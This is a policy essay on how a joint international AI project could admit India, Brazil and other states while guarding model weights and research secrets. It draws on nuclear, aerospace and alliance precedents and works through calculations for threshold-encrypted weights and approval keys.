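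These are promises to protect technology, and they give India no right to receive any. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the text creates no treaty-like obligations and leaves specific measures to later decisions. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) adds that the text does not name China. The signatories of the earlier Pax Silica Declaration said only that they would "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. Before Indian staff handled research secrets, the founders would still need separate agreements on vetting, reporting breaches and what happens to a member that breaks the rules.

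In November, India and the United Arab Emirates, both BRICS members, signed a pledge to guard sensitive technology, while Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, four of Forethought's nine founders, did not. The United States evidently saw no contradiction between BRICS membership and such a pledge. The four countries that did not sign may have had practical reasons, and their absence does not show that they protect technology badly.

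### Turkey and the F-35

Turkey was a much closer US ally than India, and it lost more over the same Russian missiles, the S-400. It had been a NATO member since 1952. It joined the F-35 programme in 2002 and planned to buy 100 of the aircraft, and its companies made more than 900 of the parts. In 2017 it agreed to buy the S-400 after failing to settle terms with Washington for the American Patriot system. The first deliveries reached an air base near Ankara on 12 July 2019, and five days later the White House announced Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme.

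The technical argument concerned the F-35's stealth, which comes from a shape and coating that send very little of a radar's signal back. An S-400 crew stationed near Turkish F-35s could watch the same aircraft take off and land day after day. Knowing exactly where each one was, the crew could learn what its faint reflections looked like from different angles, and Russia could use those data to improve its radars. American officials expected Russian technicians to help install and maintain the system, which would give Russia a way to collect the data.

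Turkey offered to set up a joint technical group to study the risk and pointed out that Greece, another NATO member, had an older Russian system, the S-300. Israeli F-35s were also flying within range of Russian S-400s in Syria. These objections have some force, since Russia could observe the aircraft without Turkey's help. But Russia would learn much less from occasionally watching an unidentified aircraft across a border than from tracking a known one from its home base for years. Nobody showed publicly that Turkey had leaked F-35 data, so its removal from the programme was a precaution.

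Removing Turkey from the F-35 programme was expensive for both sides, though far more so for Turkey. The Pentagon estimated in 2019 that Turkish companies would lose more than $9 billion in work over the life of the programme, and that moving production elsewhere would cost the United States $500 million to $600 million. Turkey had also paid about $1.4 billion towards its aircraft. Some Turkish factories kept making parts for years after the removal was announced because the programme could not replace them at once. In December 2020 the United States added sanctions on Turkey's defence procurement agency.

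Cooperation continued in other areas after the break. In January 2024 the United States approved the sale of F-16s, an older fighter, to Turkey days after Turkey ratified Sweden's entry into NATO. Getting the F-35 back was harder because Congress had barred its transfer by law while Turkey still had the S-400. In December 2025 the American ambassador, Tom Barrack, described talks on a return as the most fruitful in almost a decade, but confirmed that Turkey would have to stop operating the missiles and give them up.

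### What decided the four cases

The table sets the four decisions side by side.

| Case | Rival tie | Technology at stake | Main condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule | Varied; BIS judged risk country by country | Closed weights and AI chips | Headquarters in a favoured country, or a licence | Withdrawn in May 2025 but still on the books |
| Emirates | Huawei equipment, Chinese investments, BRICS | AI chips | Remove Chinese equipment; later, G42 and Core42 to become American | Licence-free chips from July 2026 |
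| India | S-400, BRICS, SCO | Defence technology; AI supply chains | None over the S-400 | No sanctions; joined Pax Silica |
| Turkey | S-400 | F-35 aircraft and parts | Give up the S-400 | Removed in 2019; talks on a return by late 2025 |

American treatment of the Emirates, India and Turkey did not worsen when they formed ties with BRICS or the SCO, which suggests that those ties did not decide such cases. The Emirates became a Major Defense Partner eight months after entering BRICS and received its chip privileges later. India's export status improved the year after it became a full SCO member. Turkey became an SCO dialogue partner in 2012 and stayed in the F-35 programme until its Russian S-400 missiles arrived seven years later.

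Three countries are a small sample, and their record does not prove that the ties were harmless. Washington may have improved its offers because the Emirates and India could turn to Beijing or Moscow instead, in which case the groupings strengthened the two countries' bargaining position. American policy could also shift towards a test based on membership, as the draft letter of August 2026 suggests. The letter would have made Pax Silica partners choose between the coalition and China's AI framework.

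Turkey's purchase of the S-400 explains its removal from the F-35 programme well, but it does not explain why the United States treated India, which bought the same system, differently. Part of the reason is that India had no F-35s for the S-400 to observe, whereas Turkey was about to base dozens of them in the same country as the missiles. Turkey's access to the F-35 therefore made it a greater danger to the aircraft than India, even though Turkey was a close ally and India was not.

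The rest of the explanation is political. The United States wanted India as a counterweight to China, and sanctions might have pushed India back towards Russia. In February 2025 Trump even said he was preparing the way for India to receive the F-35 eventually, although India already operated the S-400. The offer had produced no sale by the end of that year, but it is hard to reconcile with the technical case against Turkey. Either American officials would have asked India to keep the two systems strictly separate, or they were willing to take a risk for India that they had refused to take for Turkey.

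Bargaining mattered most in the Emirates. G42 made real concessions on Chinese equipment, but by 2026 the Emirati government's help in a war and its investments in America also counted in its favour. Founders negotiating with India or Brazil would feel similar pressure, because Brazil could offer electricity and minerals, and India could offer engineers and a large market. These are good reasons to want a member, but they do not lower the chance of theft. If the founders agree on security conditions before they discuss money, they will find it harder to relax those conditions for a partner they need.

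The precedents also involve things that are easier to control than model weights, which a joint project could not take back once they had been copied. Washington can stop shipping chips to Abu Dhabi and can inspect those already there. When it expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme, it kept the first Turkish aircraft, which were still in the United States, where Turkish pilots were training on them.

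## Forms of membership that keep weights and research out of reach

Since the 1960s, governments have run joint projects in which some members paid, voted or hosted equipment without learning how the technology worked. In the cases below, secrets leaked mainly through people and companies that the projects had let in. Members with limited access mostly complained that their membership was worth too little. The founders of a joint AI project could therefore probably keep the weights from such a member, but convincing India or Brazil that limited membership is worth having looks harder.

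### Shares without technology

Eurodif, a company founded in 1973 to enrich uranium for power stations, gave its foreign partners little more than a financial stake. Enrichment raises the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and further enrichment produces material for bombs. France hosted and ran the plant, while Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran helped pay for it and expected fuel in return. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion in 1974, which entitled it to buy 10% of the plant's output. It paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. Because the foreign partners did not help operate the plant, they had little chance to copy its technology or divert its uranium.

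After the revolution of 1979, Iran's new government cancelled the agreement, stopped paying and demanded its loan back. French companies claimed compensation and tried to seize the repayments due to Iran, as the law report *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others* (2021) records. The two sides settled at the end of 1991, and Iran received $1.6 billion. By then Iran wanted the fuel after all, but France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990, and Eurodif never delivered any.

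Iran remained an indirect shareholder in Eurodif. It owned 40% of Sofidif, a French-Iranian company that owned 25% of Eurodif, so its stake was 10%. *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* (Federation of American Scientists) gives these percentages for 1977, and the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) gave the same ones. The ministry explained that under the 1991 settlement Iran had no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Sofidif could sit on Eurodif's supervisory board and pass on dividends, but by 2007 France was blocking Iran's dividend under United Nations sanctions.

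The arrangement seems to have kept French enrichment methods secure, since there is no public sign that Iran learned them through Eurodif. But it failed politically. Arms Control Today reports that Iran treats the French refusal as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable, and uses it to argue for making its own fuel. If a joint AI project cut India off from its models during a quarrel, Indians who want an independent frontier model could make the same argument. The founders could reduce that danger by agreeing in advance what conduct suspends a member's benefits and letting an outside arbitrator decide each case. Eurodif operated solely under French law, which gave France a strong position in any dispute.

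Forethought's plan also includes shares that carry no technology. It reserves 10% of the project's equity for countries in good standing, meaning those that have not trained very large models without permission or attacked members, for instance by hacking them. Half of the reserve is split equally between countries and half according to population. If about 195 countries qualified, India's portion would be:

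5% ÷ 195 + 5% × (1,464 ÷ 8,232) = 0.026% + 0.889% ≈ 0.9%

Indonesia and Brazil would each get 0.2% or less. India's share would rise to about 1.2% if the nine founders and China took nothing from the reserve. These stakes are small for countries of their size, but they cost nothing, and a government caught hacking a member could lose its stake. That risk gives India a modest reason to restrain its intelligence services.

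A free stake would probably not put India on the board, because MacAskill gives seats to countries with more than 1% of the investment. To get a seat, India would have to buy some of the 23% of equity set aside for non-founding members. Buying a quarter of that would bring its total stake to about 6.7%, more than three times the average for the eight smaller founders. Only the United States would be sure of a larger vote. That purchase, 5.75% of a trillion-dollar project, would cost $57.5 billion, more than half of India's annual defence budget. India's votes would not count towards the separate requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree to major decisions.

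Shareholders would presumably also want to use the models, and Belfield describes two ways to let them. Users could send queries to a central site and receive answers, or the project could send the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each member state. Belfield compares the second method to shipping low-enriched uranium from a central plant to power stations, with inspectors watching for diversion. It would let an Indian agency adapt the model to its own needs and get answers faster, but it would also put a complete copy of the model in India. Queries are much safer, but a customer can still collect a model's answers and train a rival model on them, as OpenAI suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing in January 2025. The project could limit this by capping each customer's queries and looking for suspicious patterns.

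### Closed equipment

A state can also operate a machine without being allowed to open it. The best-known example comes from Urenco, a uranium enrichment group that Germany, the Netherlands and Britain set up under the Treaty of Almelo in the early 1970s. The European Commission (2004) says Urenco was created to develop and use centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. The three founding states share the technology. Arms Control Today contrasts this sharing with Eurodif, where partners without technical information struggled to judge decisions such as whether to invest in a new process.

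Urenco's later customers received sealed machines. France needed to replace the Eurodif plant, whose technology the European Commission called outdated and expensive. It bought centrifuges from the Urenco group's technology company and agreed to run them as "black boxes", feeding in gas and drawing off enriched uranium without looking inside. France accepted these terms even though it had nuclear weapons, decades of enrichment experience and, through the state company Areva, a half share in the manufacturer. The restriction evidently mattered less to France than getting a cheaper and more efficient plant. India might accept similar terms if sealed AI equipment gave it something it could not soon build itself.

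In a joint AI project, Indian staff could supply power, cooling and guards for a data centre near Mumbai while the project's own staff controlled the computers. Sealing is harder to enforce for weights than for centrifuges, because an inspector can see that a centrifuge has been cut open, but copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Chips can encrypt the data in their memory, but in 2025 academic researchers extracted secret keys from several such systems by placing a device between the processor and its memory. The device cost less than $1,000 to build. An intelligence service with undisturbed access to the machines would have far more money and time, so the project would need its own people or cameras in the room at all hours.

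### How A. Q. Khan took Urenco's designs

Urenco's worst leak came from inside a founding state. In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, a Dutch subcontractor that worked on the centrifuges. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) reports that Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week. He had no clearance, but his employers consented to this and many later visits. In September 1974 he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. Later that year Urenco's Dutch partner gave him German designs for two advanced centrifuges to translate, and he had unsupervised access to them for sixteen days. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978.

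Urenco already had a rule against this. *Part 1* (2021), a blog post on the affair, notes that under the Treaty of Almelo all three governments had to agree before a foreigner could see such information. In the 1960s, the United States had pressed the Dutch to classify centrifuge technology, partly for fear that a foreigner might obtain the designs. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes an American contractor's warning that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant. Although officials understood the danger, managers at a subcontractor let Khan in.

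Accounts differ on when the Dutch authorities grew suspicious. Laufer writes that Dutch intelligence began monitoring Khan soon after he started work, while *Part 1* says concerns emerged in 1975 and had no basis before then. FDO moved him away from enrichment work in October 1975, two months before he left. American intelligence officials later twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him because they wanted to keep watching him.

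The Netherlands was also slow to warn its partners. Hansard (1979), the record of the British parliament, records an MP asking why the Dutch had kept the matter from Britain and West Germany for four years. In Hansard (1980), the prime minister replied that a Dutch working party had examined how far officials understood the significance of Khan's activities, and that Britain had received the working party's report in confidence. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985 because he had not been properly summoned.

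Sealed centrifuges would not have stopped A. Q. Khan, because he copied drawings. A contractor who translated a joint AI project's technical documents or maintained its training code could copy them in the same way. The Netherlands, where Khan worked, is one of the nine founders in Forethought's plan, so excluding Brazil or India would not remove this risk. The founders would do better to apply the project's access rules directly to contractors and to require every member to report a suspected leak to the others within days.

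The stolen designs also spread well beyond Pakistan. Laufer reports that Khan had supplied Iran with more than 2,000 centrifuge components and sub-assemblies by 1995. Iran had paid into Eurodif without receiving its technology, and then got stolen Urenco technology from Khan. Withholding technology from one partner is of limited use if another project, or another member, leaks something equally good.

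### American rockets at a Brazilian launch site

Brazil has already accepted closed foreign technology on its soil. Its launch centre at Alcântara lies close to the equator, where rockets need less fuel to reach some orbits. But most of the world's space equipment contains American parts, so few customers could launch there without US permission. In March 2019 Brazil and the United States signed an agreement on protecting American technology at the site. Diário do Senado Federal's *Acordo entre o Governo da República Federativa do Brasil e o Governo* (2019) reproduces the text.

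Brazil and the United States jointly mark out "restricted areas" at the site, and only people authorised by the US government may enter them. Brazilian engineers can go in with American approval, and Brazilian police and firefighters may enter in an emergency. American officials may inspect American equipment without notice and monitor it by camera. If Brazilian customs officers want to check a sealed container, Americans open it in their presence, and the officers may not photograph or study the contents. If a rocket crashes, Brazil must return the debris without examining it unless both sides agree otherwise.

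In one clause, Brazil promised not to allow significant equipment, technology, labour or money into Alcântara from states outside the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export-control group, unless Washington and Brasília agree to an exception. Russia belongs to the group but China does not, so the clause restricts Chinese involvement and leaves Russian involvement largely unrestricted. It applies to one site and does not require Brazil to end its space cooperation with China, which includes building Earth-observation satellites. The founders of a joint AI project could copy this approach by banning Chinese and Russian equipment, staff and money from a data centre in Brazil without asking Brazil to leave BRICS.

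The political history is less encouraging. The Wilson Center (2019) recounts how an earlier version, signed in 2000, stalled in Brazil's Congress. Critics called it asymmetric and objected to its ban on customs inspections, its limits on how Brazil could spend its launch revenue, and its rule that only US-approved staff could enter parts of a Brazilian spaceport. The 2019 text lets Brazilian officials attend when containers are opened and lets Brazil spend the revenue on its space programme, though still not on large missile-capable rockets.

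The Wilson Center says Brazil can also veto people Washington approves, but the agreement's text requires only consultations if Brazil objects to someone. Brazil's lower house passed the agreement by 329 votes to 86, and it entered into force on 16 December 2019, according to the US Department of State's *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (2019).

The later version passed partly because its wording was better and partly because the centre and the far right held a majority in Congress. The objections to the first version came from left-leaning parties, and President Lula, who is from the left, won re-election in October 2026. Some Brazilian scholars remain unconvinced. *The Alcântara Agreement and the United State’s Covert Developmentalism* argues that the arrangement serves a US strategy of state support for industry and tends to limit Brazil's own space policy.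 There is little security record to judge so far, because foreign companies had launched very little from Alcântara by the end of 2025.

### Ranked partners

The F-35 fighter programme gave its members some of the technology, and how much they received depended on their tier. Britain was the only top-tier partner and contributed about $2 billion to development. Italy and the Netherlands formed the second tier. Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey paid much less and formed the third. Belfield notes that a partner's tier also affected its ability to bid for subcontracts. Washington later removed Turkey from the programme over its Russian missiles.

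Even top-tier partners had limited access to the technology. Britain threatened in 2006 to leave the programme unless it received enough technology to operate and modify its aircraft independently. It stayed after Washington gave assurances, but in 2009 an American programme official said no partner would get the source code, the software instructions that control the aircraft. The United States offered to update the software for its partners instead. Britain helped build the aircraft and flies it in combat without holding the source code, the part that most resembles a model's weights.

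Ranking partners did not protect information that had spread to small suppliers. In 2016 hackers took about 30 gigabytes of data, some of it on the F-35, from an aerospace subcontractor with around fifty employees in Australia, which would be a founder under Forethought's plan. Australian officials said the material was commercially sensitive but unclassified. A joint AI project that awarded contracts in return for investment, as the F-35 programme partly did, would create many small suppliers of this kind. It would be safer to give Indian companies work on applications than on the training system.

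A ranked AI project might let its top tier handle research secrets, its second tier test finished models, and its third tier vote and use the models. India could start in the second tier and move up if its security proved good. Its scientists would still want serious research to do. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies two promising areas for work that even the United States and China could share: ways of verifying what other developers are doing, and shared protocols.

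Other safety research carries more risk. Bucknall and colleagues point out that training models on human feedback makes them more capable as well as safer, and that testing whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons can expose state secrets. A partner could also plant a hidden weakness in jointly built infrastructure. If verification research is suitable to share with a rival, it should be suitable to share with India too. Indian engineers could build tools to detect secret training runs, which the project would need to enforce its ban on frontier training elsewhere.

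### Screening before entry

NATO, by contrast, shares secrets with every member, but examines each one's security first. An applicant has to accept the alliance's agreement on protecting information, set up a national authority to enforce it, and vet officials who will handle material classified as confidential or above. NATO security staff also inspect the applicant's security arrangements. A joint AI project could require the same of India before granting full access.

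NATO's screening failed in Estonia because a Russian spy ran the Estonian side of it. Herman Simm, a former police chief, joined the country's defence ministry in the 1990s and rose to head its security department, where he was responsible for protecting classified information and for the clearances of people who handled it. He had been working for Russia's foreign intelligence service since 1995, nine years before Estonia joined NATO. His later handler was a Russian officer posing as a Portuguese businessman, much as Sergey Cherkasov posed as a Brazilian. Estonia arrested Simm in September 2008, and a court sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison the following February.

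An inspector can check that an applicant has safes, rules and a vetting office, but may miss that the head of the office is a traitor. Repeated checks by outsiders would help, because an official like Simm could not approve his own file. The founders could also limit what security officials see. Simm had access to a wide range of documents because he controlled how they moved. The head of security at an Indian site would need to know who worked there and how the doors and networks were protected, but would not need the training code.

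The case is a weak argument for excluding weaker states altogether. NATO kept Estonia, which later became one of the alliance's most active members in catching and prosecuting Russian spies. But NATO could survive the loss of many documents because it could change its plans and codes, while a joint project would have no similar remedy once Russia had learned a training method.

Some of the groundwork for screening Brazil exists. The UK Government's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2026) covers the exchange and protection of classified information between Britain and Brazil. They signed it on 4 September 2025, but it was not yet in force in January 2026. Britain, a likely founder of the project, was evidently willing to make a security agreement with a BRICS member. It would still have to check how well Brazil follows the rules.

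### Split custody of the weights

Members can also guard the weights together without any of them holding a usable copy. Under Forethought's plan, the project would encrypt the weights, if this proves technically feasible, and distribute parts to the nine founders. Two-thirds of them, or six, would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. MacAskill proposes this mainly to stop the United States from seizing the model, but it would also make theft harder.

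Threshold encryption can keep the weights locked unless enough founders agree to open them. The project locks the weights with a secret number, the key, and gives each founder a different share of it. Any six shares can unlock the file, but five reveal nothing about the key. A smaller example has three holders, any two of whom can unlock the file. Suppose the key is 7. The project draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives the holders the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, and its value at x = 0 is the key. One point alone fits a different line for every possible key. To require six holders, the project uses a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems do the arithmetic in a way that hides the key completely from anyone with too few shares, and can let holders unlock a file together without assembling the key in one place.

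Suppose each founder has a 4% chance of losing its share in a given year, and that the losses are independent. The chance that a thief gets exactly six shares is the number of ways to choose six founders from nine, multiplied by the chance that those six lose their shares and the other three do not:

84 × 0.04⁶ × 0.96³ ≈ 0.0000003

Adding the much smaller chances of losing seven, eight or nine shares gives about 3 in 10 million. If each founder held a complete copy instead, the chance of losing at least one would be 1 − 0.96⁹, or about 31%.

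Adding key-holders can even make theft less likely. If India, Brazil and Indonesia received shares and the rule stayed at two-thirds, a thief would need eight of the twelve shares. At the same 4% risk for each holder, the chance of theft would fall to about 3 in a billion. If the project added the three holders but still required only six shares, the chance would rise to 3 in a million. The project can therefore admit a state with weaker security as a key-holder and still protect the stored weights very strongly, provided that it also raises the threshold.

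The calculation depends heavily on the thefts being independent. If all the founders kept their shares in the same kind of device, a single flaw could expose every share at once. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, that would be more than 3,000 times as likely as six separate thefts. The project could reduce this risk by using equipment from different makers.

A larger weakness is that a model has to be decrypted to run. While it answers queries or continues training, usable weights are in the memory of the data centre's chips, and a thief who breaks into those computers does not need any founder's share. Split custody would therefore hardly change the developer's 20% yearly risk in the earlier example if most of that risk came from attacks on running machines. It protects backups, older models and finished models that the project has decided not to use, but not research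 secrets. The project should run its newest models at as few sites as possible, whoever holds the keys.

Keys can also give members power over what the project does. Belfield, writing about controls on AI chips, describes chips that would start a large training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically, so any party could veto the run. India could hold one of these approval keys without seeing the weights or the training code, and a spy who stole it would learn nothing about how the model worked. The chips would need new security features that take years to develop.

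The drawback is that India, or someone putting pressure on India, could block a run that the others wanted. Requiring approval from two-thirds of members instead of all of them would reduce that danger. Kill switches need more caution. Forethought's plan would make them available to the leaders of all the founding states. If any one of twelve members could shut down the data centres alone, and each had a 4% yearly chance of losing control of its switch, the chance that at least one would lose control in a given year is about 39%.

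### Second-class membership and the example of Intelsat

Indian or Brazilian critics could fairly call most of these arrangements second-class membership. Their governments would help pay for a project whose most important knowledge belonged to others, and might vote on technical questions without the information to judge them, as Eurodif's partners did. To India, a permanent division between founders and other members could look much like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it refused to sign.

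Defenders of limited access can point to Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to own and run a global communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States kept control at first while sharing ownership. It began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed votes from other members worth 12.5% of the total. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously. Many developing countries joined, including India, Brazil and Indonesia, and the Soviet Union's rival organisation remained small.

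The terms improved for the other members under agreements that took effect in 1973, when Intelsat capped the American vote at 40% and took over management of the system from an American company. INTELSAT (1971) set up an Assembly of Parties in which every state had one vote, so Indonesia had the same vote as the United States, and decisions on matters of substance needed two-thirds of those voting. But on general policy the assembly could mostly only express views and make recommendations to the bodies that ran the system. A member's weight on the governing board depended on its investment share, which was based on how much it used the satellites.

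Intelsat shows that developing countries will join an organisation in which a superpower has far more votes than they do. It is weaker evidence that they would accept votes without access to the technology, because the 1964 agreements gave members free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, as Forethought notes. The United States kept its military satellites separate from Intelsat, which it could not easily do with a frontier model that is useful to both civilians and armies. Washington also decided early to leave developing countries out of the founding negotiations, partly because it expected them to demand one vote per country, so they held votes under rules that richer states had written.

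The promise to renegotiate may be the most useful part of the precedent. European governments accepted American control in 1964 because they expected to be technologically stronger when they negotiated the permanent agreements. MacAskill's draft treaty contains a similar promise, with permanent arrangements due by 2045 or five years after AGI arrives, whichever comes first. India might accept a lower rank for a few years if the treaty set out how it could rise. But AGI could leave the United States much stronger than it was in 1964, and Forethought concedes that Washington may then be less willing to give up influence. A date for new talks would help India more if it already held something the founders needed, such as an approval key or a large block of votes.

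The ratings in the table are judgements of how each design would work in a joint AI project, inferred from the precedents and calculations above.

| Design | Security effect | Legitimacy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shares without technology | Strong, because the member has no weights or methods to lose | Low, especially if the host alone can suspend benefits |
| Use of models through queries | Strong for weights, though answers can help to train a rival model | Moderate if the treaty guarantees access |
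| Closed equipment on a member's soil | Good for research secrets; weights are safe only if nobody can open the machines unseen | Moderate if the rules are reciprocal and the benefits are large |
| Ranked partners | Good if secrets stay in the top tier; small contractors remain a weak point | Moderate if members can rise |
| Screening, then full access | Weakest, because it can miss spies already in place | High |
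| Split custody of weights | Very strong for stored copies; none for running computers or research secrets | High if the candidates hold key shares, low if only the founders do |
| Approval keys for training runs | A stolen key reveals no secrets, but more members can block a run | High, because the member has real power |
| Weighted votes with a date for renegotiation | Little effect alone; depends on what voters are allowed to read | Moderate, rising if the date is binding |
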